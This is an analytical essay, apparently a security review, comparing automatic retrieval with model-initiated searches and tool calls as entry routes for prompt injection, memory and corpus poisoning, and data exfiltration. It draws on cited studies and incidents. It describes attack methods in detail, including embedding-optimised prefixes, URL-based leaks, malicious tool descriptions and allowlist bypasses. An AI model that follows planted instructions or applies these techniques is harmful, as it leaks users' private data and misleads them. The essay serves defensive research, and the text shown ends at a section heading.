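Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for personal assistants and applied it to OpenClaw, an agent that can access a user's messages, files and accounts. They count an attack as successful if the agent leaks a private item, takes a forbidden action, or causes harm after the attacker has stopped supplying input. Memory attacks can cause this delayed harm. They report critical vulnerabilities when OpenClaw processes prompts, uses tools and retrieves memories.

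*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. If the model requested that search, the attacker's text enters as requested text and later returns as automatically retrieved text. A policy that was strict only about automatically retrieved text would catch it when it returned, if the policy covered memories.

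It is harder to say how often such attacks work from start to finish. Chu reports a 98.2% injection success rate for MINJA, a 2025 attack in which the attacker only sends queries to the agent. That rate measures how often records get into memory. For the attack to do harm, a later question must also retrieve the record, and the model must act on it. Chu found no benchmark in the surveyed papers that tests attacks across sessions, although Wang and colleagues' definition of success includes harm in a later session.

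### The route or the open store

These attacks all involve retrieval, but in nearly all of them, someone the organisation had no reason to trust could also put text where the system would find it. Changing one of these factors while keeping the other the same would show which matters more.

Limiting Copilot's automatic retrieval to text written inside the company would do much more to stop the attack than replacing automatic retrieval with searches by the model. If an employee asked about parental leave, the model would search the mailbox for parental leave, and the attacker's email would rank highly for the same reason as before. If Copilot instead inserted only text written inside the company, the email would never get in, and the attacker would need an employee's account or an employee's help.

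Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, blames EchoLeak on what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. His explanation does not mention how the malicious text reached the model. Both automatic retrieval and searches that the model runs can expose it to such text.

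Ravia offers a better reason to blame retrieval. He writes that in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the chatbot to a malicious resource or the attacker could steal only very limited data. EchoLeak removed both restrictions. Removing the user's choice makes an attack more dangerous, because users can avoid a suspicious page but can't avoid an email they don't know Copilot will read. But an agent that decides for itself what to search for also removes that choice. The danger comes from letting a ranking algorithm pick from a store that outsiders can write to, whether the system or the model starts the search.

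Zou and colleagues also report figures from tests of their planted texts on systems that do more than insert the closest passages. They planted five texts per question in each case.

| How the system used the store | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inserted the five closest passages** | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| **Used a model trained to draw on passages as needed (Self-RAG)** | 77% | 87% | 73% |
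| **Assessed the quality of passages before using them (CRAG)** | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| **Let an agent run its own searches** | 72% | 58% | 52% |

The attack did worst against the agent, with success rates 25 to 41 percentage points lower than for plain insertion. Supporters of stricter rules for retrieved text can fairly cite this result, but it doesn't show that the agent was more likely to reject planted texts. The attacker had aimed the texts at the user's question, while the agent wrote its own search phrases, so fewer planted texts may have reached it. Zou and colleagues report only success rates for the agent, not how many planted texts it read. Even at the lowest success rate, the attacker got the chosen answer for more than half the questions.

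The attack still succeeded for at least 73% of questions against Self-RAG and CRAG, which both add some judgement about the retrieved passages. This seems to weaken the claim that retrieved text is dangerous because it arrives before the model can judge whether it is needed. Zou and colleagues explain that the planted texts are relevant to the questions. An attacker writes them to be relevant, so a relevance check will tend to let them through.

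Organisations that respond to these attacks also tend to look at where the text came from. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to keep external communications out of Copilot in certain contexts. They recommend that a system never mix content from outside senders directly with a user's internal documents and query. This comes close to a stricter rule for retrieved text, since it applies when the system assembles the context. But it would block a stranger's email and admit a colleague's, although both arrive by the same route.

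Automatic retrieval still adds some risk of its own. A system that retrieves passages for every question exposes the model to planted text even when the question needs no outside information. Only the surrounding software can stop a passage before it reaches the model, because neither the user nor the model has seen it yet. An operator could therefore let the system automatically insert only text that strangers can't write or alter. The model could still search for outside emails when a task called for them, and the usual restrictions on a tainted context would then apply.

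Such a rule uses both the text's route and its origin, and both are necessary. If it ignored origin, it would restrict the handbook's page on parental leave as much as the attacker's email. Even with origin included, the rule would make Copilot leave out some relevant outside messages, as Reddy and Gujral point out.

The operator would also have to know which stores strangers can write to, and that isn't always obvious. Wikipedia is a standard source for RAG systems and looks like a reference work, but Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents.

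## The case for stricter rules on text the model asked for

An operator can let the system insert only text that strangers can't write, but still has to decide what the model may fetch for itself. For example, if an employee asks about a country's new visa rules, the company handbook won't have the answer, so the model has to search the web.

Supporters of stricter rules for requested text can argue that a model that chooses its own reading can reach any public page, whereas an automatic retriever usually searches a managed store. The model chooses based on titles, summaries and tool descriptions, all of which an attacker can write, and one page can lead it to the next. Its requests can also leak private data through search queries, web addresses or tool inputs.

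Automatic retrieval from a local store has no such outgoing channel, because the software compares the question with passages on the organisation's own machines. An attacker who planted one of those passages doesn't learn from the search what anyone asked. Even an automatic web search can send the user's words before the model has read anything from outside, but a model that has already read a hostile page may write its next request under the attacker's influence.

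This position is mostly an inference from attacks and product rules. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict what their models may request, but neither argues that requested text deserves less trust than retrieved text.

### How a request carries data out

Suppose a woman asks an assistant that can read her email to find a hotel near a conference. One hotel site belongs to an attacker and contains an instruction to open a booking page whose address ends with the name of the guest's employer. The assistant finds the name in her email, adds it to the address and opens the page. Even if the page shows only room prices, the attacker now has the name, because a web server receives the full address of each page a visitor requests and commonly logs it.

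OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that such a request can happen in the background, for instance when an agent loads an image or previews a link. The user may never notice, and the assistant's answer may contain nothing sensitive.

Who receives a request depends on its type. A web address goes to the site's owner, and a tool's inputs go to whoever runs the tool. A search query goes to the search company, so an attacker would normally need another way to see it.

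The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* describes an attack of this kind on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches and reads on its own. The attacker sent an innocent-looking email about a restructuring package. Hidden text in it directed the agent to find the employee's full name and address in the inbox, then open a supposed staff directory on the attacker's server. The researchers who found the flaw said such an attack would have been nearly impossible for a business customer to detect.

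Data can also leave by routes other than the model's requests. In EchoLeak, it left when the employee's browser loaded an image in Copilot's answer. In May 2026, Willison described a similar flaw in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its own user without approval, and images in those emails could send data to an attacker when the user opened them. A rule that covered only the pages and files a model asks to read would have missed both flaws.

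### Stealing data through a tool's inputs

An attacker can also receive the data directly by supplying the tool. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a malicious tool on a public platform and waits for people to install it. The attacker doesn't know what a user will ask, which other tools the user has or which model runs the agent.

A tool normally receives only the inputs the agent gives it. To steal a conversation, the attacker has to get the agent to select the tool and copy the conversation into its inputs. The tool's code can then send it to the attacker. Earlier research covered tool selection and malicious code but largely ignored the inputs. Jia and colleagues trained a language model to write names and descriptions for the tool, rewarding the model when test agents picked the tool and passed their context to it. The test agents served 800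 simulated users.

The researchers measured how closely the inputs matched the text the attacker wanted:

score(A, C) = 1 − Lev(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

Here A is the text the agent passed to the tool, C is the text the attacker wanted, and |A| and |C| are their lengths in tokens. Lev(A, C) is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. If an agent passes on a 20-token message with one token changed, the score is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95.

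In the main test, the agent ran on Qwen-3-8B, the model also used for the test agents in training, and served 200 new simulated users. When the attacker wanted the user's current message, the agent picked the malicious tool 92% of the time, and the text it then gave away was almost a word-for-word copy, with an average score of 0.99. For the conversation history, the figures were 89% and 0.85. When the attacker wanted a list of the user's other tools, the agent picked the malicious tool 86% of the time and gave away an average of 65% of the names. On six other models, including GPT-5.1, the selection rate ranged from 56% to 85%.

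The attack was weaker against a real product. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the malicious tool in 22 of 100 trials, with an average score of 0.77 in those 22. It had 20 tools to choose from, so random choice would have produced about 5 selections. The simulated users in training had only three to five legitimate tools, so competition from more tools may explain part of why the attack was weaker.

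Existing defences helped little. Four detectors missed 97% to 100% of the malicious descriptions, which were plausible and contained no explicit instruction to steal anything. Two versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection picked the malicious tool at most 10% of the time, compared with 34% to 67% for the ordinary version. But the ordinary version picked the correct tool only 18% of the time even without an attack, so these results are weak evidence about capable agents.

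ContextLeak is good evidence for controlling requests. In most cases, the malicious tool was the first and only one the agent called, and the agent sent the data in that call, so distrusting the tool's output would have come too late. Jia and colleagues suggest checking a tool's inputs for sensitive context, but they warn that legitimate tools often need some of it, as a weather service needs a location.

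The attack is weaker evidence for distrusting requested text, because the agent hadn't requested the text that steered it. That text was the tool's description, which was already in the context when the agent chose a tool. An operator could therefore also stop the attack by vetting descriptions before they enter the context.

### Recommending pages that an attacker wrote

A request can also do harm by bringing back false evidence. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents*, measured how often manipulated web content leads search agents to recommend what an attacker is promoting. In the study, an honest user asks for something like a good password manager. The attacker publishes pages promoting an invented brand but can't change the search engine's ranking, take over well-known sites or see the agent's instructions.

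An attacker can't know exactly what an agent will type into a search engine. Chen and colleagues therefore defined a query cluster for each task, made up of the main question and related searches that an agent would probably run. Any search in the cluster returned at least one planted page, while all other searches returned only genuine results. The software also treated the agent's first search as the main question, whatever its wording.

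The study therefore assumes that the attacker has already won a place in the search results. If p is the chance of winning that place and s is the success rate once the pages are there, the overall chance of success is

p × s

At the study's highest overall success rate, 31.4%, an attacker whose text reached the results one time in ten would succeed about 3% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on 264 attack cases each, using six kinds of attack on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The average success rate was 13.4%, but it varied with the model and the kind of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's target, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate at 31.4%.

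| What the attacker planted | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden instructions to the agent** | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| **Hidden false claims** | 2.4% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| **A false claim only in the search summary** | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| **One source with false authority** | 14.2% | 0.0% | 27.3% |
| **Three sources that seem independent** | 24.8% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
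| **An authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both** | 37.2% | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The models almost always ignored hidden instructions, but planted evidence misled many of them. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack's success rate rose from 39% with one planted source to 55% with two and 77% with three that seemed independent. Repeating the same source or moving the planted pages down the list of ten results made little difference.

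Summaries influence which pages an agent opens, but a false summary alone rarely changed the final recommendation. That weakens the argument that titles and descriptions can steer an agent, at least for web search, where the agent can compare a summary with the page and other results. In ContextLeak, the agent had only the description to judge by.

Models from the same company differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the attacker's target in 12.5% of cases, while the larger Sonnet never did. Chen and colleagues warn that users who choose a cheaper model may get weaker protection without knowing it. Sonnet often detected signs of coordination among the planted pages and answered from the others. In a small side test with no attack, however, it also dismissed a genuine agent platform or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases.

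Searching more didn't reliably protect a model. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case and still endorsed the target in 9.1% of attacks. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches and seemed to rely more on its training.

These results support caution about the open web, but the study had no condition in which software inserted the same pages automatically. Chen and colleagues expect the weakness to affect any system that builds an answer from a small set of sources, including ordinary RAG assistants. An assistant that automatically received three planted reviews could make the same bad recommendation.

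### Which addresses a model may open

Some deployed rules already depend on where a request came from. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents a tool that lets Claude open web pages but not construct their addresses itself. Claude can open an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message, the output of a tool that the developer runs, or search results. Addresses that Claude produces by running code don't count.

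This would block the hotel attack. The address ending with the employer's name has never appeared in the conversation, so the software would refuse to open it, however persuasive the attacker's instruction was.

The rule has gaps. Willison (2025) pointed out that many applications paste untrusted text into the user's message, so an attacker's address can look as if the user supplied it. The attacker still has to write that address in advance, without knowing the private data. But an attacker who supplies several addresses can learn something from which one the model opens. If the model chooses among n addresses, each choice can reveal up to

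log₂ n bits

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice between two pages can therefore reveal whether the user has a certain illness, and a choice among 32 can reveal 5 bits. A long series of choices can spell out a name.

Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had exploited this weakness. At the time, Claude could also open links it found on pages it had fetched, so a hostile site could lead it from page to page and record its choices. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it has since stopped Claude from opening links it has seen only on fetched pages. Claude can still open addresses returned by its search tool.

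Some risk remains, so Anthropic recommends using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers can limit the number of fetches or restrict Claude to a list of approved sites. They can also arrange for Anthropic not to retain data, but Anthropic warns that website publishers may keep anything in the web addresses Claude requests.

Attackers can get around lists of approved sites. Willison describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI, which could load images from a Google domain. Google Forms used the same domain, so an attacker could use a form to collect the contents of dozens of emails. OpenAI notes that a link to a reputable site may redirect the visitor elsewhere.

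OpenAI checks the exact address instead. A separate crawler explores public web pages much as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. Before an agent opens a page or loads an image automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records. If the address is there, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

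*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post by security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, adds that OpenAI appears to treat any address the user types as safe for that chat. The two companies' rules therefore give different results in several ordinary cases.

| Address | Anthropic's web fetch tool, since July 2026 | OpenAI's link check |
|---|---|---|
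| **Typed by the user** | Opens | Opens |
| **Returned by a web search** | Opens | Opens if the crawler has recorded it |
| **Found only on a page the model fetched** | Blocked | Opens if the crawler has recorded it |
| **A famous page the model remembers** | Blocked unless the address has appeared in the conversation | Opens if the crawler has recorded it |
| **Written by the model to include private data** | Blocked | Warning, or the agent tries another site |

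OpenAI's check also doesn't stop an agent from leaking information through its choice of which page to open. Rehberger notes that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this, and that a large website may already have enough recorded pages for an attacker to use. He suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would slow the leak but not end it.

Search queries can leak data too. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a related check on the searches Deep Research runs and the pages it opens. If the software detects that a request would send a third party information the assistant learned in the conversation, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request.

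### Controlling a request and labeling its result

All these rules restrict the act of requesting, but none provides a general reason to distrust the text that comes back. OpenAI states that its link check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. Its Lockdown Mode restricts outgoing requests more strictly but doesn't guarantee this either. According to a help page that Willison (2026) quotes, hostile instructions in a saved web page or an uploaded file "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response".

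A request can be safe to send even if its result can't be trusted, and vice versa. A model that opens a scam site at an address the user typed may send out nothing private, but it gets back text that nobody should trust. If it sends a patient's name and diagnosis to a respected medical site, it may get back excellent advice, but it has disclosed information it should have kept private. The policy for secrets, which checks who may receive each piece of data, should therefore govern the request, while trust labels govern the result.

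The circumstances of a request can still affect the label in one way. Suppose a hostile page persuades the model to open the company's travel policy from three years ago instead of the current one. The old policy is genuine and only staff could have written it, but the attacker influenced the choice. The hostile page has tainted the context, so the model's request is untrusted too. The label of the result should then be

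label(result) = label(request) ⊔ label(source) = U ⊔ T = U

Requesting a document makes it less trustworthy only if something untrusted could have influenced the request. Lowering the document's trust level for this reason changes nothing inside a context that is already tainted, but it matters if the agent saves the document to memory or passes it to another agent. The same rule applies to automatic retrieval when the software builds its search query from a conversation that contains a stranger's email.

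Live websites raise a separate concern, because a server can vary its reply depending on who requests the page. In Paul's attack, the site showed its hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's page-fetching software. A person who checked the same address in a browser would have seen something else. A live page therefore deserves more suspicion than a reviewed copy in a local store, where the reviewer can expect the model to receive the same words. But the danger comes from the outside server, and it would be just as great if software loaded the page automatically.

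A stricter rule for all requested text would also cover many requests that never leave the user's computer. When a coding agent opens a local file by name, no outsider receives the file name or can tailor the reply. If only the user could have written the file, the rule would slow the agent without blocking a leak or catching a false claim.

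## Which route is easier for an attacker to reach?

Planted text has to enter the model's context, and then it has to change what the model does. As with the planted web recommendations, the overall chance of success by either route is the product of the two chances:

P(success) = P(entry) × P(effect | entry)

where P(effect | entry) is the chance that the text works once the model has it. The formula holds as long as text that stays out of the context has no effect. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, use the same formula to measure attacks on web research agents, and they saw no success without entry.

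The chance that planted text reaches the context needs to be treated separately from the chance that the model acts on it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker plants an email in a company's mailboxes and a page on the web, both about hotel bookings. When an employee asks about hotels, automatic retrieval inserts the email 90% of the time and the model acts on it in 5% of those cases, so the attack succeeds for 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of questions. A web search by the model returns the page only 20% of the time, but the model acts on it in 40% of those cases, which gives 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%. The page is therefore more dangerous, even though the email is far easier to get into the context. If better training cut the 40% to 15%, the page would succeed only 3% of the time and the email would become the more dangerous of the two, although neither text had become harder to place.

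How often each route operates matters too. Automatic retrieval may run for every question, while the model may search the web for only one in five. Over 100 questions about hotels, the attacker could then expect 4.5 successes from the email and 1.6 from the page, even at the page's original success rate of 8% per search.

### Getting one passage into a similarity search

Much of the early research on indirect prompt injection assumed that the malicious text would reach the model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the user asked an assistant to respond to the latest email, which was the attacker's, or in which the document store held only the malicious text.

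The researchers ran their tests on 11 document collections used to compare search methods, ranging from about 26,000 scientific papers to 8.8 million web passages. For each collection, they took 100 questions, planted one item per question and checked whether that item appeared among the five passages the system retrieved.

An item containing only the attacker's instructions never appeared in the results for any collection. This is expected with a similarity score, since an order to ignore other sources has little in common with a question about nutrition or company shares.

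The attacker can fix this by adding a short prefix that brings the item closer to the target question. A program tries many prefixes and keeps those that score best. The attacker only needs to send text to the embedding model and get the numbers back, a service that OpenAI and other companies sell to anyone. They don't need to see the store's other documents or the model's inner workings. With a ten-token prefix, the planted item reached the top five for 94% of questions on average.

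| Collection | Documents | 3-token prefix | 5-token prefix | 10-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SCIDOCS** | 26,000 | 24% | 78% | 100% |
| **NFCorpus** | 36,000 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| **TREC-COVID** | 171,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 88% |
| **Natural Questions** | 2.7 million | 7% | 49% | 99% |
| **HotpotQA** | 5.2 million | 11% | 80% | 100% |
| **MS MARCO** | 8.8 million | 8% | 35% | 74% |
| **Average of all 11** | | 28% | 63% | 94% |

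The only other collection below 80% was ArguAna, at 78%. Its queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, so a ten-token prefix may be too short to resemble one closely. On ArguAna and MS MARCO, prefixes of around 15 tokens usually raised the rate above 80%. An older method, which puts a copy of the question in front of the planted text, reached only about 20% on ArguAna.

Knowledge poisoning starts with an advantage over prompt injection in any system that ranks by similarity, because a false answer to a question is already about the right subject. When Chang and colleagues planted plain misinformation with no prefix, it reached the top five results for 46% of questions on MS MARCO, 56% on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA.

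An attacker could make a prefix for $0.21 per target question with embedding models from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and for at most $0.76 with the most expensive service in the study. With three open models, making one took between 1.6 and 7.6 minutes on one data-centre processor. On a collection of financial questions, the attack came close to a perfect score against all eight embedding models tested, and larger and newer models gave no protection.

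The search finishes before the language model runs, so a better model can lower the chance that a planted passage works but can't keep the passage out of the context.

### Why competition matters more than size

A store with millions of documents might seem harder to attack than one with thousands. The rule for entry shows why it needn't be. If the system retrieves K passages, a planted passage d gets in when

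cos(q, d) > s_K(q)

where s_K(q) is the score of the Kth-best genuine passage for question q. Chang and colleagues set K to 5 and call this score the corpus competition level.

Suppose a planted passage scores 0.78 and the fifth-best genuine passage scores 0.64, so the planted passage gets into the top five. If the company adds a million cooking recipes that each score 0.20, the fifth-best genuine score is still 0.64 and the planted passage stays in. But if the company adds five pages that answer the question and each score 0.82, the planted passage drops out.

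The measurements fit this account. On NFCorpus, the fifth-best genuine passage scored about 0.64 on average, and the attack always succeeded. On MS MARCO, that passage's score averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. Chang and colleagues found no relation between a collection's size and the attack's success, though they compared only 11 collections, too few to reveal a weak relation. A larger collection can still help the defender indirectly when the extra documents cover the same subject and compete for the same questions.

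The easiest questions to attack should therefore be those the store covers poorly. A company with a clear, current page about parental leave has some protection on that subject but very little on subjects nobody has written about. Retrieving more passages also helps the attacker, because the tenth-best genuine passage never scores higher than the fifth-best. A planted passage can therefore get in with a lower score under OpenAI's default of ten than under the five used in this study. The extra genuine passages may then dilute its effect, as they did in some of the poisoning experiments, so the attack may fail even though the passage was retrieved.

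### What the attacker has to know

Each prefix targets one question. Rewording the question before retrieval lowered the entry rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and the attacker could recover the loss by preparing the prefix for several wordings at once. An attack on many unrelated questions would need many prefixes and probably many planted items.

Chang and colleagues conclude that an attacker probably also needs some knowledge of the target's embedding model, because prefixes made for one model worked unevenly on others. Prefixes made with OpenAI's model reached the top five results 74% of the time on average across the models tested, but those made with a small Qwen model did so only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's model.

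They also acknowledge a larger gap. They tested only plain embedding search, while many commercial systems add a reranker or hybrid search. A reranker is a second model that processes the question together with each candidate passage, then reorders the passages. Hybrid search combines embedding similarity with keyword matching.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested rerankers in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, a PoisonedRAG-style attack produced the attacker's answer for 88% of questions when the system only retrieved passages. The rate fell to 13% when the system also split documents into smaller pieces and reranked them. Both rates depend on whether the planted text reached the model and whether it then changed the answer. Since the questions and the model stayed the same, most of the drop probably comes from planted text not reaching the model. The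 splitting broke up text that the attacker had written to work as a whole, and the reranker preferred passages that answered the question directly.

Nie and colleagues then attacked the fuller system with a planted document in which every piece could stand alone as an answer. The attack succeeded 92% of the time, and at least 70% of the time in the least favourable arrangement they tried, which used very small pieces. Their main setting gives the attacker openly available models of the same type as the target's, a stronger assumption than Chang and colleagues make.

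The evidence on hybrid search, which combines keyword and embedding search, is similarly mixed. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a simple version blocked every attack that used a pair of planted documents tuned against the embedding model. But keyword matching helps an attacker who knows some of the user's words. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that knowing two words picked at random from the query was enough to get planted text through hybrid search for 39.5% of 162 long scientific queries. So these additions make a system much harder to enter for an attacker who prepared only for embedding search, but far less so for one who expects them.

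### When the agent writes the query

Attackers face one more obstacle when an agent words its own searches. Chang and colleagues tested this on real emails from the energy company Enron. They gave an agent a tool for searching one employee's mailbox, wrote ten questions answerable from its emails, and planted one malicious email per question.

The agent often reworded the user's question heavily. When asked how many deal discrepancies occur each day and which types are most common, it ran one search for just "deal discrepancies". This rewording made the simple method of copying the user's question into the planted email less effective. When the agent had to draft a reply, that method got the email into the top five results only 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In the other tasks, the email still made the top five every time. The method did worse in the drafting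 task because the rest of the email had so little to do with the question that the copied words couldn't make up for it.

The optimised prefix got the email into the context 98% to 100% of the time in every task, even though the researchers had prepared it for the original question and not the agent's rewritten version. Rewriting therefore stopped a crude attack some of the time but almost never stopped a careful one. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that research a topic over many searches, also concludes that rewriting makes it harder to get a single page retrieved but isn't a reliable defence.

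The same tests show that an attack can reach the context and still fail. In one task, the planted email was meant to make the agent run a program that would steal login keys. The email reached the context in every run, but a single GPT-4o agent ran the program in only 2% to 4% of them. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the optimised emails also reached the context in every run, and the theft succeeded in 72% to 80% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted a request from another agent and never received the email behind it.

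The experiment shows that strangers who can write to a data store can still reach the model through it when the model does the searching. It is weaker evidence on whether a model's own searches are safer than automatic retrieval, because it didn't test automatic retrieval on the same mailbox.

### Borrowing the rank of a popular page

On the open web, an attacker's page must also rank well in a search engine, and ranking depends on more than similarity to the query. A new page may never appear in the results, and Chen and colleagues did not estimate how likely it is to appear.

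Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov describe an attack that doesn't require publishing a new page. The attacker adds a comment to a Reddit thread or edits a public wiki page that agents already read. The page already ranks well, and the attacker needs only an ordinary account.

They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research agents. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved belonged to sites where users write the content, and the same few pages came up repeatedly for different questions on a topic. For each topic and agent, the researchers picked the most frequent such page and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. To avoid polluting the real web, they used software to insert the words into the search results before the results reached the agent.

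The altered page reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs. Once there, it led the agent to mention the invented name in the report in 38% to 51% of cases. For the agent called Co-STORM, the two chances were 60.6% and 50.6%, so

0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307

or about 31% of all runs. Zhang and colleagues call entry the bottleneck. Planting text on three pages, or across a whole forum, raised the entry rate to between 66% and 90%.

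How often the attack reached the agents depended heavily on the topic. Public forums have long discussions about how to cancel a cable subscription, and the agents kept returning to those threads. For supplements that build muscle or reduce weight, the agents rarely found the same forum page twice, and the attack almost never reached them. The choice of agent also matters. For the same questions, user-written pages made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI Deep Research.

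The main results somewhat favor the attacker because they assume that the added words survive moderation and appear in the search engine's short summary, which the attacker can't control. But when the researchers placed the text at the end of a full Reddit thread, where it made up at most 4% of the words, the agents still mentioned the invented name in 30% to 53% of the runs that the text reached.

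### Being the tool that the model picks

An attacker can also supply a tool, as in ContextLeak. The attacker then writes both the description the agent uses to choose the tool and the output that enters the context.

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied competition among tools that do the same job. It covered ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and language detection, with five real tools for each. Before the attack, agents chose each tool roughly 20% of the time, as expected if the five were equal. The attacker then rewrote the name and description of one tool over several rounds, checking after each round how often agents chose it. Its share rose to 34% with Llama 3.1, the most resistant of six models, and to 82% with DeepSeek.

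This attacker is a legitimate supplier on a tool marketplace, who can see the rival tools, some of the users' requests and usage statistics. Without the requests or the rival tools, the attacker still reached about 60%, compared with about 80% with full knowledge. The attack takes little skill. Adding the same few sentences of praise to any description worked better than tailored rewriting on five of the six models, and reached 89% on Grok 3 Mini. The fixed praise was easier to counter, though. When the system first reworded every description in neutral language, tools with the fixed praise were chosen only 20% to 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 63% for tools with tailored descriptions.

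*Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) found a weaker effect from descriptions alone. It studied skills, which are packaged abilities that a user installs in an agent, and tested each of eight target skills against six others that did similar work. Across eight models, the attack raised the target's share of selections from 15.2% to 63.5%. But the attacker also published a ready-made prompt, which the user copied, and this prompt asked for details that only the target's description mentioned. When users wrote their own prompts, changing the description raised the share only from 15.4% to 27.4%.

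WebMCP, a new protocol that lets a web page offer tools to a visiting agent, gives an attacker another way to reach the agent. Many pages run scripts from other companies, for advertising or shared code, and a compromised script can add a tool to the page or replace one. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested such attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted the runs in which the agent called the attacker's tool and sent it data from the task. An extra tool with a neutral name and description got no calls. Misleading descriptions, such as one presenting the tool as a required step, raised the average to between 36% and 61% of runs. Replacing a real tool with a malicious one of the same name worked in 94% to 100% of runs.

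| Study | Access the attacker needs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sneh and colleagues** | A tool listed beside four rivals, and data on its use | About 20% | 34% to 82% |
| **Wang and colleagues, description only** | An installed skill with six rivals | 15% | 27% |
| **Wang and colleagues, full attack** | The same, and a user who copies the attacker's prompt | 15% | 64% |
| **Lee and colleagues, misleading description** | Control of a script on the page | 0% | 36% to 61% |
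| **Lee and colleagues, replaced tool** | Control of a script on the page, before the agent first uses the real tool | 0% | 94% to 100% |

When a script replaces a tool, the model's judgement makes little difference, because the model chooses the correct name but gets the attacker's tool. Newer models were therefore no better at avoiding this attack, while the average success rate of one kind of misleading description fell from 74% on older models to 59% on newer ones. Lee and colleagues stopped the replacement attack by refusing any second tool that used an existing name but came from a different source. For misleading descriptions, they limited the data that tools from outside companies could receive. The agent still called the attacker's tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

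The need to be chosen does cost the attacker something. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested ten models with tools that returned a fake error message containing harmful instructions. When the agent had no legitimate alternative to the malicious tool, the attack succeeded in 39% of cases on average. When the malicious tool had to compete with a real one, it succeeded in 15% of cases if it relied on a similar name and 30% if it relied on a boastful description. If the error message works equally well each time the agent sees it, the chance of entry was about

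0.15 / 0.39 ≈ 0.38 with the similar name

0.30 / 0.39 ≈ 0.77 with the boastful description

These are rough estimates, since the tests with and without competition used different sets of cases.

### Who can write, publish or list

Entry rates in these experiments range from zero to 100% on both routes, so the route alone is a poor guide to how exposed a system is. What the attacker is allowed to write is a better guide.

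Automatic retrieval is usually the easiest target for an attacker who can write to the store. One item and less than a dollar of computing can be enough, and often no agent rewords the query. Anyone with the address can write to a mailbox, as EchoLeak showed, and anyone who can share a file with an employee may be able to write to a shared drive. Only an insider or someone with a stolen password can write to a handbook that only the personnel department edits.

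An attacker who can only publish on the web can't alter a private data store, so they can normally reach a model only through its own searches. A comment on the right page can reach most of the research that agents do on a popular topic. This attacker can't reach a company's assistant if it never reads the web, but can if the company's software inserts web results automatically, even when the model hasn't requested them.

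Listing a tool is open to almost anyone, but a listing reaches nobody until a user or an administrator installs the tool. The selection rates for marketplace tools and skills all start after that point, so the full chance of entry is

P(entry) = P(installed) × P(chosen | installed)

and none of these studies measures the chance of installation. If one user in a thousand installs a malicious tool and the agent then picks it 80% of the time, the chance of entry for a random user is 0.08%. That may still suit an attacker who wants any victim out of a million users, since it would mean 800 of them. It is a poor way to reach one particular company, especially if that company decides for itself which tools its employees can install.

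## Do models resist planted text better when they asked for it?

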